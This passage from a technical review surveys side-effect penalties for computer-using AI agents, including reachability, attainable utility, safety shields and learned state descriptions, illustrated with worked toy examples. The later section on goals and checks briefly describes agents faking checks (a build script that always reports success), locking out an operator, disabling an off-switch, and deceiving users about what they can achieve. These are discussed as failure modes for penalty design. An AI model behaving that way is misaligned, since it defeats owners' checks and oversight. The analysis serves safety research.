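Passing the test doesn't show that the list is complete. The test covers only pairs that appear often in the logs, and the dangerous calls never appear there. It also checks only one step back, so it can miss a dependence on much earlier events. Checking further back requires more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous call too, only two of the seven pairs failed in the sandbox without confirmation, and the grid had no testable pairs left.

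Even a small dependence on history could matter. Baheri and Wei prove that if history can change the probabilities of a call's results by a total of at most η, the bound on harm over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. The sandbox allows 10 calls and has a risk budget of 0.05, so an η of 0.01 could use up the whole budget. The test can't rule out an η that small, because chance alone could produce apparent differences of up to about 0.20.

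In this sandbox, such errors may make little difference. The calculated risk was 0.00, even though the method allows for errors of several percentage points in its estimates. This suggests the shield had removed nearly every call whose listed results could lead to harm. If so, the guarantee depends mostly on those lists, and omitting a possible result from one of them would invalidate it.

### Blocking calls and subtracting penalties

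Baheri and Wei's method blocks actions instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, so it needs no weight β. But it can't let an agent accept a small loss in exchange for a large benefit. It also requires the designer to specify in advance which states are unsafe, a requirement that reachability penalties were meant to avoid.

The same 16 abstract states would make a reachability penalty easy to calculate, but facts that work well for a shield can work badly for a penalty. Suppose the agent can enter and leave the protected directory and gain and give up write access, but confirmation never lapses once given. At the start, when none of the four facts is true, all 16 combinations are reachable. Receiving confirmation makes the eight combinations without it unreachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Deleting a temporary file sets the latch, which also gives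 0.5, so the agent would be penalised as much for getting permission as for issuing a destructive call.

Penalising each fact separately, with a weight of 0 for confirmation, removes the penalty for getting permission. The latch is still a problem because it doesn't record what the agent destroyed, so deleting a scrap file incurs the full penalty and deleting the user's thesis afterwards adds nothing. A list used for a penalty should contain facts about the things that can be lost, such as "a readable copy of the thesis exists".

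### Reachability on real systems

No published work appears to have computed relative reachability over a real operating system. The closest work uses hand-written rules for each tool to determine whether an agent's individual actions can be undone.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer-service agents. Its state consists of typed fields, like those in a bookings database, and a person writes down which tools undo which others and at what cost. Before each call that would change something, the system searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. It scores the sequence by its weakest step, from 0 to 1, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. This resembles the unreachability penalty because it considers only the way back to one earlier state. In tests with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, average task reward rose in 8 of 18 model-domain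 combinations, but task reward doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty modelled on attainable utility to coding tasks, but uses scores from overseers instead of calculated attainable utilities.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) cite relative reachability as a precedent in *Can You Undo It?*, but they classify tools by hand. They sort 536 tools into five classes, ranging from read-only calls to disclosures that nobody can take back. When one author reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original classification, partly because of different assumptions about who could perform the recovery and who might have seen the change.

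They also tested some undo procedures on real software, with an explicit list of what counts as the state. For Git, the list includes the latest commit on the branch, the staged changes, the working files and any pending merge. It leaves out Git's internal history of branch movements and some timestamps. The documented way to undo a commit did not restore everything on this list when a merge was pending. If the list had left out pending merges, the test would have missed this failure.

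In another test, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and the agent then dropped the table to undo its own work. The database looked as it had before the agent started, but the other person's row was gone. A do-nothing baseline wouldn't count this loss, because without the agent there would have been no table to add a row to. The stepwise baseline would count it if the list of facts includes the table's rows and the agent has no copy of the lost one.

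## Can the representation be learned?

A handwritten list covers only what its author thought of. One can instead train a program on records of a machine in use to produce a short description of the machine's state. The training objective determines what the description includes. Researchers have mostly chosen objectives to make agents learn faster or plan better, not to protect what people value.

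### Describing SafeLife with one number

Turner and colleagues (2020) learned the state representation for an attainable-utility penalty in SafeLife. The agent sees a 25 × 25 window of the grid. It can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. Its reward depends only on a task, such as building grey cells on marked squares, and not on the fragile green patterns nearby.

Training had three stages:

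1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learned to reduce each shrunken greyscale picture of the game to a single number.
2. That number became the reward for an auxiliary goal. Over a million steps, another network learned Q(s, a), the highest discounted total of the number that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s.
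3. The agent then learned the task for 3.9 million steps, with the reward r(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|. Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and the weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The study compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, and their learning algorithms were PPO and DQN. One replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. The last received a raw penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. All the agents except the DQN one learned with PPO, so the table compares them with the unpenalised PPO agent. Side effects are damage to green patterns, scored with SafeLife's distance measure.

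| Task | Learned encoding | Random projection | Raw difference from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | More reward, 28% of the side effects | Less reward than the encoding, slightly fewer side effects than PPO | Less reward than the encoding, few side effects |
| Remove red cells | Similar reward, about 75% of the side effects | Same as PPO on both | Less reward, far fewer side effects than the encoding |
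| Build, more green patterns | Less reward, 63% of the side effects | Slightly worse than the encoding on both | Less reward than the encoding, fewer side effects |
| Build, with random spawners | 111% of the reward, 39% of the side effects | Same reward as the encoding, 52% of the side effects | Usually no reward |

The raw penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks partly because nothing there changes by itself, so the difference from the starting state is close to the side-effect score. In the task with spawners, cells change regardless of what the agent does, as parts of a computer's state would, and the agent wandered erratically. DQN also did very poorly on this task. The paper lists the random projection as another failure here in one sentence, but its figures and discussion contradict that.

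Surprisingly, one number was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the best attainable result for many goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They also suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards the task, which would explain how a penalised agent could earn more reward than an unpenalised one.

They then tried encodings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers on the easier building task. Longer encodings usually led to more side effects. Goals built from them were harder to learn, so the estimates of Q were probably worse. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one didn't help either. These results are evidence about what a network can learn in a million steps, but they don't show that coarse descriptions are better in themselves. When every episode used a new level, an encoding of 16 numbers reduced side effects considerably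 without lowering the reward.

The results don't transfer easily to a computer. An autoencoder learns to reproduce pictures, so it keeps whatever takes up most of the picture. A screenshot looks the same before and after an agent deletes a file in a closed folder. Turner and colleagues also did not test the method where the agent sees only part of the state, as is normal on a computer. Overman and Bayati's 2026 penalty for coding tasks relies on overseers' scores rather than a learned encoding.

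### Separating what the agent controls

Another objective keeps only the parts of the state that the agent can influence. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an exogenous part x and a remainder e. The split is valid if

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

The next value of x depends only on its current value, while the next value of e can depend on everything, including the action a. In the paper's example, an agent adjusts a mobile phone network. It can't influence how many customers make calls, so the number of calls only adds noise to its reward, and removing that noise speeds up learning.

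A clock fits the definition of x. The agent can't damage x because it can't affect it, so a penalty can leave x out of its sum. The model of the machine must still include x, because the clock determines when the nightly backup runs.

When the exogenous variables are unknown, Dietterich and colleagues search for them in recorded transitions. They look for the largest part of the state, x, for which the action and the rest of the state add almost nothing to predictions of its next value, x′. The two parts together must also be enough to reconstruct the full state.

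This search can overlook things the agent has never touched. Suppose a folder of photographs stayed the same throughout the recordings. The method first subtracts each variable's average, which turns an unchanging variable into a row of zeros. It can then reconstruct the folder perfectly without storing it in either part. The photographs aren't exogenous by the definition, since the agent could delete them, but the recordings contain no sign of this.

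An inverse model is given the state before and after an action and infers which action the agent took. An encoder trained this way should keep the effects of actions and drop everything else. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) takes two observations several steps apart and predicts the first action between them. Among the encoders that predict best, it chooses the one that produces the fewest distinct descriptions. Without that preference, an encoder that copied the whole observation would do equally well.

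In a test, the method recovered the nine positions of a robot arm filmed in front of a television, flashing lights and moving toys, and ignored the background. An autoencoder merged positions that looked alike, and a single-step inverse model merged three distinct positions.

Lamb and colleagues prove that their method finds the right description under certain assumptions. One is that the agent can get from any relevant state to any other within a fixed number of steps. As they point out, this excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot becoming permanently stuck or damaged. The proof therefore doesn't cover the environments where an undiscounted reachability penalty can be nonzero. The four-state machine violates the assumption if the agent can delete the data file.

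*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) found a further problem. In one simple environment, the method merges states that behave differently, so the resulting description can't predict where a sequence of moves will end. The same kind of error made a lost cache look recoverable on the two-cell machine. The paper's remedy is to also train a forward model, which predicts the next description from the current one and the action.

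A recent method combines both kinds of model. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train an encoder to minimise

L = L_forward + λ · L_inverse

where L_forward is the error in predicting the next description and L_inverse is the error in inferring the action. In one test, the agent controlled one dot while a second moved at random. The encoder could use 64 dimensions, but it used only two, for the position of the controlled dot. In another, the agent could move a triangle but not turn it, and pictures reconstructed from the description showed a blur averaged over all its orientations.

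### A clock, a log and a folder of photographs

To see what an inverse model would keep on a computer, suppose the four-state machine also has a clock, a log that records the name of each command, and a folder of photographs that the agent never touched during training.

| Part of the machine | What it reveals about the latest command | Does the encoder need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Nothing, if every command takes one tick | No |
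| Log | Everything | Yes |
| Data file and cache | Often which command ran, but the log already gives this | No, as long as the log is visible |
| Photographs | Nothing | No |

The encoder should drop the clock, but whether it does depends on timing. If rebuilding the cache takes a minute and clearing it takes a second, the clock helps identify the command, so the encoder may keep it. The agent's habits can have a similar effect. If the agent always runs backups at midnight, the time predicts the action. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that training data from such an agent can make an encoder keep information about things the agent doesn't control.

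The log is a bigger problem. Suppose the encoder keeps only the last line of the log, which names one of three commands. The inverse model can read the action from that line, so its error is 0. The forward model's error is also 0, because the next line will name the command the agent is about to run. This description minimises the combined objective without recording whether the data file exists. The agent can always run any of the three commands, so all three descriptions stay reachable and the penalty for deleting the data is 0. With an inverse model that looks several steps back, the encoder would have to keep several lines, but it could still ignore the file.

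Hiding the log during training solves this problem. The changes to the data file and the cache are then the only clues to the command, so the encoder needs both. But the learned description still needs a mask, and the designer has to know that the log is there and also hide every other record of the agent's actions, such as its transcript and the shell's command history.

The photographs are harder to deal with. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their method may discard information unrelated to the actions in the training data, and they consider this a feature. It often is one for planning, since moving a robot arm doesn't require information about what is on television. But it can be a serious fault in a side-effect penalty, because if the agent later overwrites the photographs, the description stays the same and the penalty is 0.

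Letting the agent run destructive commands on disposable copies of the machine during training would help. The encoder would then be trained on states from before and after photographs were deleted, and would learn to distinguish them. However, the designer would have to make sure that training damaged every kind of thing worth protecting, which again requires a list of those things.

### Learning which state came first

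A third group of methods tries to learn irreversibility directly from the order of events. Recordings often show a vase whole and then broken, and almost never the reverse. A program that learns this pattern could detect damage without a model of the environment or a baseline.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function h that gives each state a number, which should rise as time passes. With one of their training rules, h maximises the average of

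Δh − λ · (Δh)²

where Δh is the change in h over one step. The first term rewards increases and the second keeps them from growing without limit. A reversible change happens about equally often in both directions, so h gains nothing by rising in one of them. The side-effect penalty is then proportional to any increase in h.

In a 7 × 7 world, an agent moved at random and broke any vase it walked into. The function stayed level while the agent walked around, but it jumped by a similar amount each time a vase broke. A hundred broken vases would therefore add about a hundred times as much as one, which isn't true of relative reachability when the state lists each vase separately.

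Rahaman and colleagues also added a clock to the state. The function tracked the clock, rising by a constant amount at every step, though most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. They concluded that the method might be vulnerable to misleading signals like this.

In the worst case, h measures only time. For a single step, Δh − λ · (Δh)² is highest when Δh = 1/(2λ). If the state includes a clock, h can equal the clock reading divided by 2λ, which gives exactly this increase at every step. No other function can score higher, and this one increases by the same amount whether or not a vase breaks. The network in the experiment hadn't learned this function, but better training would bring it closer. A log that gains one line per step would cause the same problem as a clock.

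Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use a classifier instead. It sees two observations from the same recording, in random order, and estimates which came first. To score an action, they ask how likely it is that the state before the action would also appear after the resulting state. A freely reversible action scores about 0.5 and an irreversible one scores 0. They prove that

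score ≥ ½ · (probability of returning to the earlier state)

where the probability assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings. An action that scores 0.05 therefore has at most a 10% chance of being undone.

With a timestamp in each observation, the classifier can always be right by comparing two times, so it doesn't need to learn anything about vases or files. Every action then scores 0. The theorem still holds, because the agent never returns to a state with the same timestamp. But one of the paper's two methods rejects any action whose score is too low and chooses again, so it would reject every action.

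Hiding the clock isn't enough, because a computer has many other numbers that mostly go up, including process IDs, database row IDs and the length of every log. An agent's habits can also mislead the classifier, which may treat running the tests as irreversible if the agent always edits a file first. To reduce this risk, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on agents that keep learning and behave partly at random.

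Random behaviour causes a different error, because a random agent rarely completes a repair. Suppose an agent picks one of three commands at random and undoing an action takes five particular commands in a row. The paper's lower bound on the score is then (1/3)⁵/2, or about 0.002, so an action that a competent agent could easily undo may look almost permanent. Reachability therefore can't be measured from recordings of a clumsy agent, and recordings of a skilled one can mislead too. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a craftsman who repairs broken pottery. From recordings of his work, h would learn that vases tend to become whole.

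Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replace the classifier with a count. After each action, their program waits up to K steps to see whether the agent returns to the earlier state. It records y = 1 if so and y = 0 if not, and updates a running estimate Φ for that state and action:

Φ ← (1 − α) · Φ + α · y

The agent loses reward in proportion to 1 − Φ and can go back one step when an action turns out much worse than expected. Together, these reduced falls by more than 99.8% in a small gridworld with a cliff, but the ability to go back accounted for most of the improvement. The count is easier to interpret than a classifier, but it requires states to match exactly, so y would always be 0 on a computer with a visible clock. The designer still has to decide when two states are the same before the program can learn how often the agent returns to one.

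### Predicting which components break

In the most relevant recent work on software, people choose the description and a model learns only how actions change it. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that edit one part of a larger system. A change can pass all the tests in its own project and still break another service that depends on it.

They represent the system as a set V of components, such as services and libraries, each of which is either working or broken. The label for a change a in state s is its "blast set":

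B(s, a) = {v in V : the working-or-broken status of v changes}

The paper states that this label replaces the full state difference. The label leaves out a new timestamp or log line unless the addition makes a component stop working. Other recent models of software, including CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld, predict what the agent will observe next, such as the output of a command. If a change breaks a service outside the agent's workspace, that output can still look normal.

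To collect training data, Su and colleagues restore a system to a saved state, make one change, run the checks and record what broke. They repeat this with other changes from the same state, so that differences in outcome come from the changes. A language model then learns to predict the blast set from a description of the change and the known dependencies.

The usual alternative is to follow the dependency graph and assume that everything connected to the change will break. On simulated systems, this scored 0.431 on F1, compared with 0.571 for the learned model. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed failures and false alarms. The model did better than the graph on failures that spread through links missing from the graph, but worse on those that spread along recorded dependencies.

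The main experiment tested whether this training helps an agent act. Each agent listed the components that a planned change would affect, then chose which ones to update in advance. All the agents used models with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers built their own versions of CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld at that size.

| Agent | Affected components found, simulated systems | Left broken per task, simulated systems | Affected components found, real libraries | Left broken per task, real libraries |
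|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 44% | 0.60 | 28% | 0.39 |
| CWM version | 53% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.35 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld version | 56% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.36 |
| Software World Model | 59% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.31 |

The agent clearly improved but still missed about half of the affected components in real libraries. Su and colleagues note that they would need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to show that learning about consequences caused the gain. In a separate test on simulated systems, plans based on predicted failures scored 0.757 out of a possible 0.95. Checking every dependent component before acting scored 0.780 or 0.826, depending on the penalty for each check. Observing the outcome is therefore better than predicting it when the penalty is small.

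The blast set has two gaps when used for a reachability penalty. It covers only components that have a check, so an agent could erase the photographs without changing it. It also treats all failures alike, whether a one-line edit would fix the component or its only database is gone.

The designer could adapt the training procedure to close the second gap. After each change on a restored copy, the designer could let a capable agent try to repair the damage, then record which listed facts became true again. A model trained on those results would predict which losses are permanent. A failed repair would show only that this agent didn't find a way back, so some recoverable losses would look permanent. Someone would still have to add the photographs to the list to close the first gap.

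## Does measuring attainable goals remove the need to choose a state?

A penalty could protect the photographs only if the description of the machine covered them, whether people wrote that description or a program learned it. Attainable utility seems to avoid this requirement. It compares how well the agent could pursue a set of goals from the actual state and from the baseline, so perhaps a designer can list goals without defining a state.

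### Unreachable stars and lost keys

Alexander Turner, who led the research on attainable utility, writes online as TurnTrout. His *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argues that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can get what they want, and that it is a mistake to think of impact as a change in the state of the world. Losing your keys can matter a lot even though it changes the world's state very little, whereas jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change it enormously and matter to no one.

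In another thought experiment, a $20,000 bonus feels just as big to someone who has no idea what anything is made of as to someone who has studied physics. Turner concludes that our sense of impact doesn't depend on how finely we describe the world. But Turner concedes that the description must be able to represent whatever one cares about, which rules out treating everything as a single state.

The stars have an equivalent on a computer. Suppose the four-state machine also has a one-bit label that no program reads, and the agent can change it once, permanently. The machine then has eight states. Changing the label or deleting the data leaves four of them reachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for either action. A penalty based on the goal of having the data file would be 0 for changing the label.

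Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on the essay, doubts that this counts against states. A useful agent's model of the world ignores the air molecules the agent displaces, so a distance measured in that model would already ignore the stars. The designer of the machine could likewise drop the label from the description. But an agent's model keeps what serves the agent's own purposes, and an agent that is freeing disk space may represent a folder of photographs only as a number of gigabytes.

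### Random goals

Goals have to be defined over something. If they are functions of the state and the description merges two states, no goal can distinguish them. In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues even ran relative reachability as a version of their own penalty.

Lindner and colleagues say that practical versions of attainable utility use reachability tasks as goals, which amounts to relative reachability on a sample of states. This is less true of Turner's own experiments. Each goal in the 2019 gridworlds gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the SafeLife goal came from a learned encoding.

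Just five random goals were enough in those gridworlds. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that goals are correlated, so an action that interferes with one tends to interfere with many. However, a gridworld contains little that is irrelevant to the test. In the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna objects that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

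The four-state machine shows how this weakens a penalty. Each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The agent can go to the best reachable state and stay there, so a goal's long-run value is that state's reward, which averages n/(n + 1) when n states are reachable. Deleting the data reduces the number of reachable states from four to two, and the average value falls from 4/5 to 2/3, a penalty of about 0.13.

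If the environment also has a volume control with ten levels, deleting the data reduces the number of reachable states from 40 to 20. The best of 20 random rewards is nearly as good as the best of 40, so the penalty is only about 0.02. With a thousand levels it is about 0.00025, whereas relative reachability gives 0.5 in every case.

Turner has replied that in a real system the goals would score the agent's observations, so they would not need a description of the world. The agent's ability to achieve even arbitrary goals should then change when it gains or loses a lot of power, because power helps with almost anything. That may be right for an agent that takes over a network or gets locked out of it, but it works less well for ordinary damage. An agent with a drawing program can put almost any picture on the screen, so it can still achieve a goal that rewards certain pixels after deleting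 every document on the disk.

### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues take a middle position. They start from goals: side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. An agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. The method rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown second task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

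The sum runs over possible future tasks i. F(i) is the probability of task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it from state s, and γ is the discount factor. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any step.

This reward alone gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away from the hungry person, since some future task might involve sushi. The method therefore uses a hypothetical reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents attempt the future task, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. If they need n and n′ steps, the task is worth γ^max(n, n′), so the agent gains nothing from keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway.

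When actions have certain results, γ^max(n, n′) is the smaller of γⁿ and γ^n′. Compared with an agent that did nothing, the agent therefore loses

γ^n′ − min(γⁿ, γ^n′) = max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0)

This is the same as the term for one state in relative reachability. In the experiments, each future task was to reach one state, and F gave every state the same probability, so the method produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The group proves that the method gives the agent no reason to interfere in environments without chance events, but leaves environments with chance events to later work.

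The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the Sokoban levels, the agent collects coins and can push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Sokoban, two boxes | Sokoban, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
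| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A sample of ten future tasks was enough for these results. But the exact method could not handle even three boxes, and the neural network still left about one side effect per episode with three boxes.

The calculation still uses states, even though its justification is about tasks. The network learned from goal states the agent had already encountered. On a computer with a visible clock, those states can never recur, so the extra reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The designer would first have to remove the clock from the state description.

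The designer can usefully vary F. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of F open and suggest learning it from human feedback. A designer could also let a task succeed in any state where some fact is true, such as "the data file is present", instead of requiring a single target state.

### Two goals on the four-state machine

Suppose the designer chooses two goals, "data present" and "cache present". Each goal is worth 0.9ⁿ if the agent needs n commands to make it true, and 0 if the agent can't make it true. The penalty is the average loss in value compared with the do-nothing baseline, where both goals are worth 1. The machine also has a log that every command adds to, and the agent can permanently erase the entries from before it started.

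| What the agent does | Value of "data present" | Value of "cache present" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the cache | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Deletes the data | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deletes the data, then clears the cache | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Erases the old log entries | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the log does not change the 0.05 or the 0.5, because no goal involves it and no other command depends on it. If the agent can again earn 1 for clearing the cache or 1.2 for deleting the data, it clears the cache at any weight β between about 0.44 and 20. With relative reachability and a log of the first command, the range was only 1.6 to about 2.3.

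The last row shows the drawback of this robustness. If erasing the old entries earns 1.1, the agent does so at any weight above 0.2 and never clears the cache. Adding a third goal, "old log entries intact", corrects this, and the agent then clears the cache at weights between about 0.67 and 30.

The extra goal also lowers the penalty for deleting the data from 1/2 to 1/3, because the average now covers three goals. The designer can avoid this by summing the losses instead of averaging them. The penalty is then 0.1 for clearing the cache and 1 for deleting the data, however many other goals there are.

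### Checks that a computer can run

On a real machine, a goal can be an executable check, a program that tests something and reports pass or fail. Programmers and administrators already write many such checks.

| Check | Losses it would register | Damage it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The project builds and its tests pass | Missing source code, compilers or libraries | Documents, photographs and anything else the build doesn't use |
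| The latest backup restores, with the right contents | Deleted or corrupted backups, a lost encryption key | Work done since the backup |
| An operator can log in | Revoked credentials, broken network settings | Everything the operator finds afterwards |

To estimate a goal's value, the designer could run the goal's check on a copy of the machine. If the check passes, the value is 1. If it fails, a capable agent tries to repair the copy, and a repair that takes n commands gives a value of 0.9ⁿ. The designer then does the same with a copy on which the original agent did nothing. This method doesn't require a description of the full state, but the copies don't include the remote services the machine uses.

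The discount factor has to suit the length of ordinary repairs. With a discount factor of 0.9 per command, a goal that takes 20 commands to restore is worth only 0.12, so a tedious reinstallation looks almost as bad as a permanent loss. With a factor of 0.99, the same goal is worth 0.82.

Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve, so a check that the agent can fake is nearly useless. If the agent can replace the build script with one that always reports success, the goal "the project builds" is worth at least 0.9 whatever happens. Deleting all the source code then reduces that goal's value by at most 0.1, the same as clearing a cache. The check has to run from somewhere the agent can't write to, and it has to test the outcome itself. For example, restoring a backup and comparing its contents is better than reading the backup program's success report.

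John Wentworth raises a more general version of this problem in a comment on Turner's essay. People's goals concern things in their own picture of the world, and those things may not exist. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts. An agent that only has to preserve what that person expects to achieve could do so by deceiving them, while an agent that has to preserve their actual ability to make ghosts happy has nothing to preserve. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't yet good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

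The result also depends on who has to be able to reach the goal. Turner's argument is about what people can achieve, but the formula measures what the agent can achieve. If an agent changes the operator's password and doesn't share the new one, the operator is locked out, but "an operator can log in" loses only 0.1 of its value because the agent can undo the change with one command. For goals like this, the designer should count only repairs that the operator could make without the agent's help, which would reduce the value to 0.

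The absolute difference in the original formula also penalizes improvements the user requested. Suppose the build is broken, the user asks the agent to fix it, and the fix takes five commands. Under the do-nothing baseline, "the project builds" has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and after the fix it has a value of 1. A penalty on all change therefore penalizes the agent 0.41 on that goal for making the fix. Counting only losses avoids this but removes the protection against agents that gain power, such as by disabling an off-switch. A designer could count losses for the owner's checks and gains for a few goals about the agent's own permissions.

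Overman and Bayati's 2026 penalty for language-model agents, which uses overseers' scores in place of goal values, also charges for change in either direction.

### Who chooses the goals

Existing checks are a convenient start, but they mostly protect work that programmers were already testing. Much of the harm Zhong and colleagues recorded was outside the project folder. An administrator can add checks for backups and logins, but only the owner knows that one folder holds a thesis and another old downloads, so the owner has to supply some goals and say which matter more.

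The checks need different weights because equal weights can lead the agent to choose the worse harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Similarly, an agent with equally weighted checks would destroy the thesis rather than two replaceable downloads. Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify these values an open question.

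Any short list of goals will miss some losses. For example, every check can still pass after a secret key leaks. Separate checks can also miss that two goals are no longer attainable together. If a disk has room for either of two projects but not both, the check for each project would pass. Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover most complex ones, because an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. This reasoning holds for the vases but fails when the projects compete for disk space.

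The main disagreement is whether choosing goals is easier than teaching an agent everything people value. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Daniel Filan suspects that a workable measure needs a representation very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Getting that representation may take as much human input as learning people's values directly, in which case the penalty would be unnecessary. Filan calls this an impression more than a belief. Krakovna answers that the goals only have to cover a broad enough sample of what people care about, which seems unlikely to be as hard as learning their values.

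A similar exchange follows TurnTrout's essay. One commenter, riceissa, thinks the agent would need a detailed understanding of human values. Matthew Barnett replies that slightly wrong goals may be good enough, since they are only used to detect damage and the agent never pursues them.

For a computer, each side seems right about a different kind of damage. Wiping a home directory would make many checks fail at once, so a rough set of goals will probably detect it, but deleting one photograph affects only a check that opens that photograph.

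### What remains of the choice of state

Goals replace the part of the state description that decides what counts as a loss. Krakovna explained the advantage in a later forum reply. If a goal rewards having a vase in the room, its value doesn't change when the designer starts distinguishing green vases from blue ones. Relative reachability does change, because it has more states to average over. But a reachability penalty can be just as stable if its targets are sets of states, such as all states that contain a vase. The benefit comes from choosing targets that people care about, which either formula allows.

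The designer still needs a state description to predict what the agent could do next. Suppose the only goal is "cache present", and the agent deletes the data and then clears the cache. The penalty should be 1, but it would be at most 0.1 under a model that records only the cache.

The goals can also help to determine this description. Starting from groups based only on whether the cache was present, Dean and Givan's algorithm identified the data file as relevant too. In principle, then, the designer could choose the goals and derive the rest of the description from them. But the algorithm needs a full list of transitions, which nobody has for a real computer, so the designer would have to use trial repairs to find out which other facts matter.
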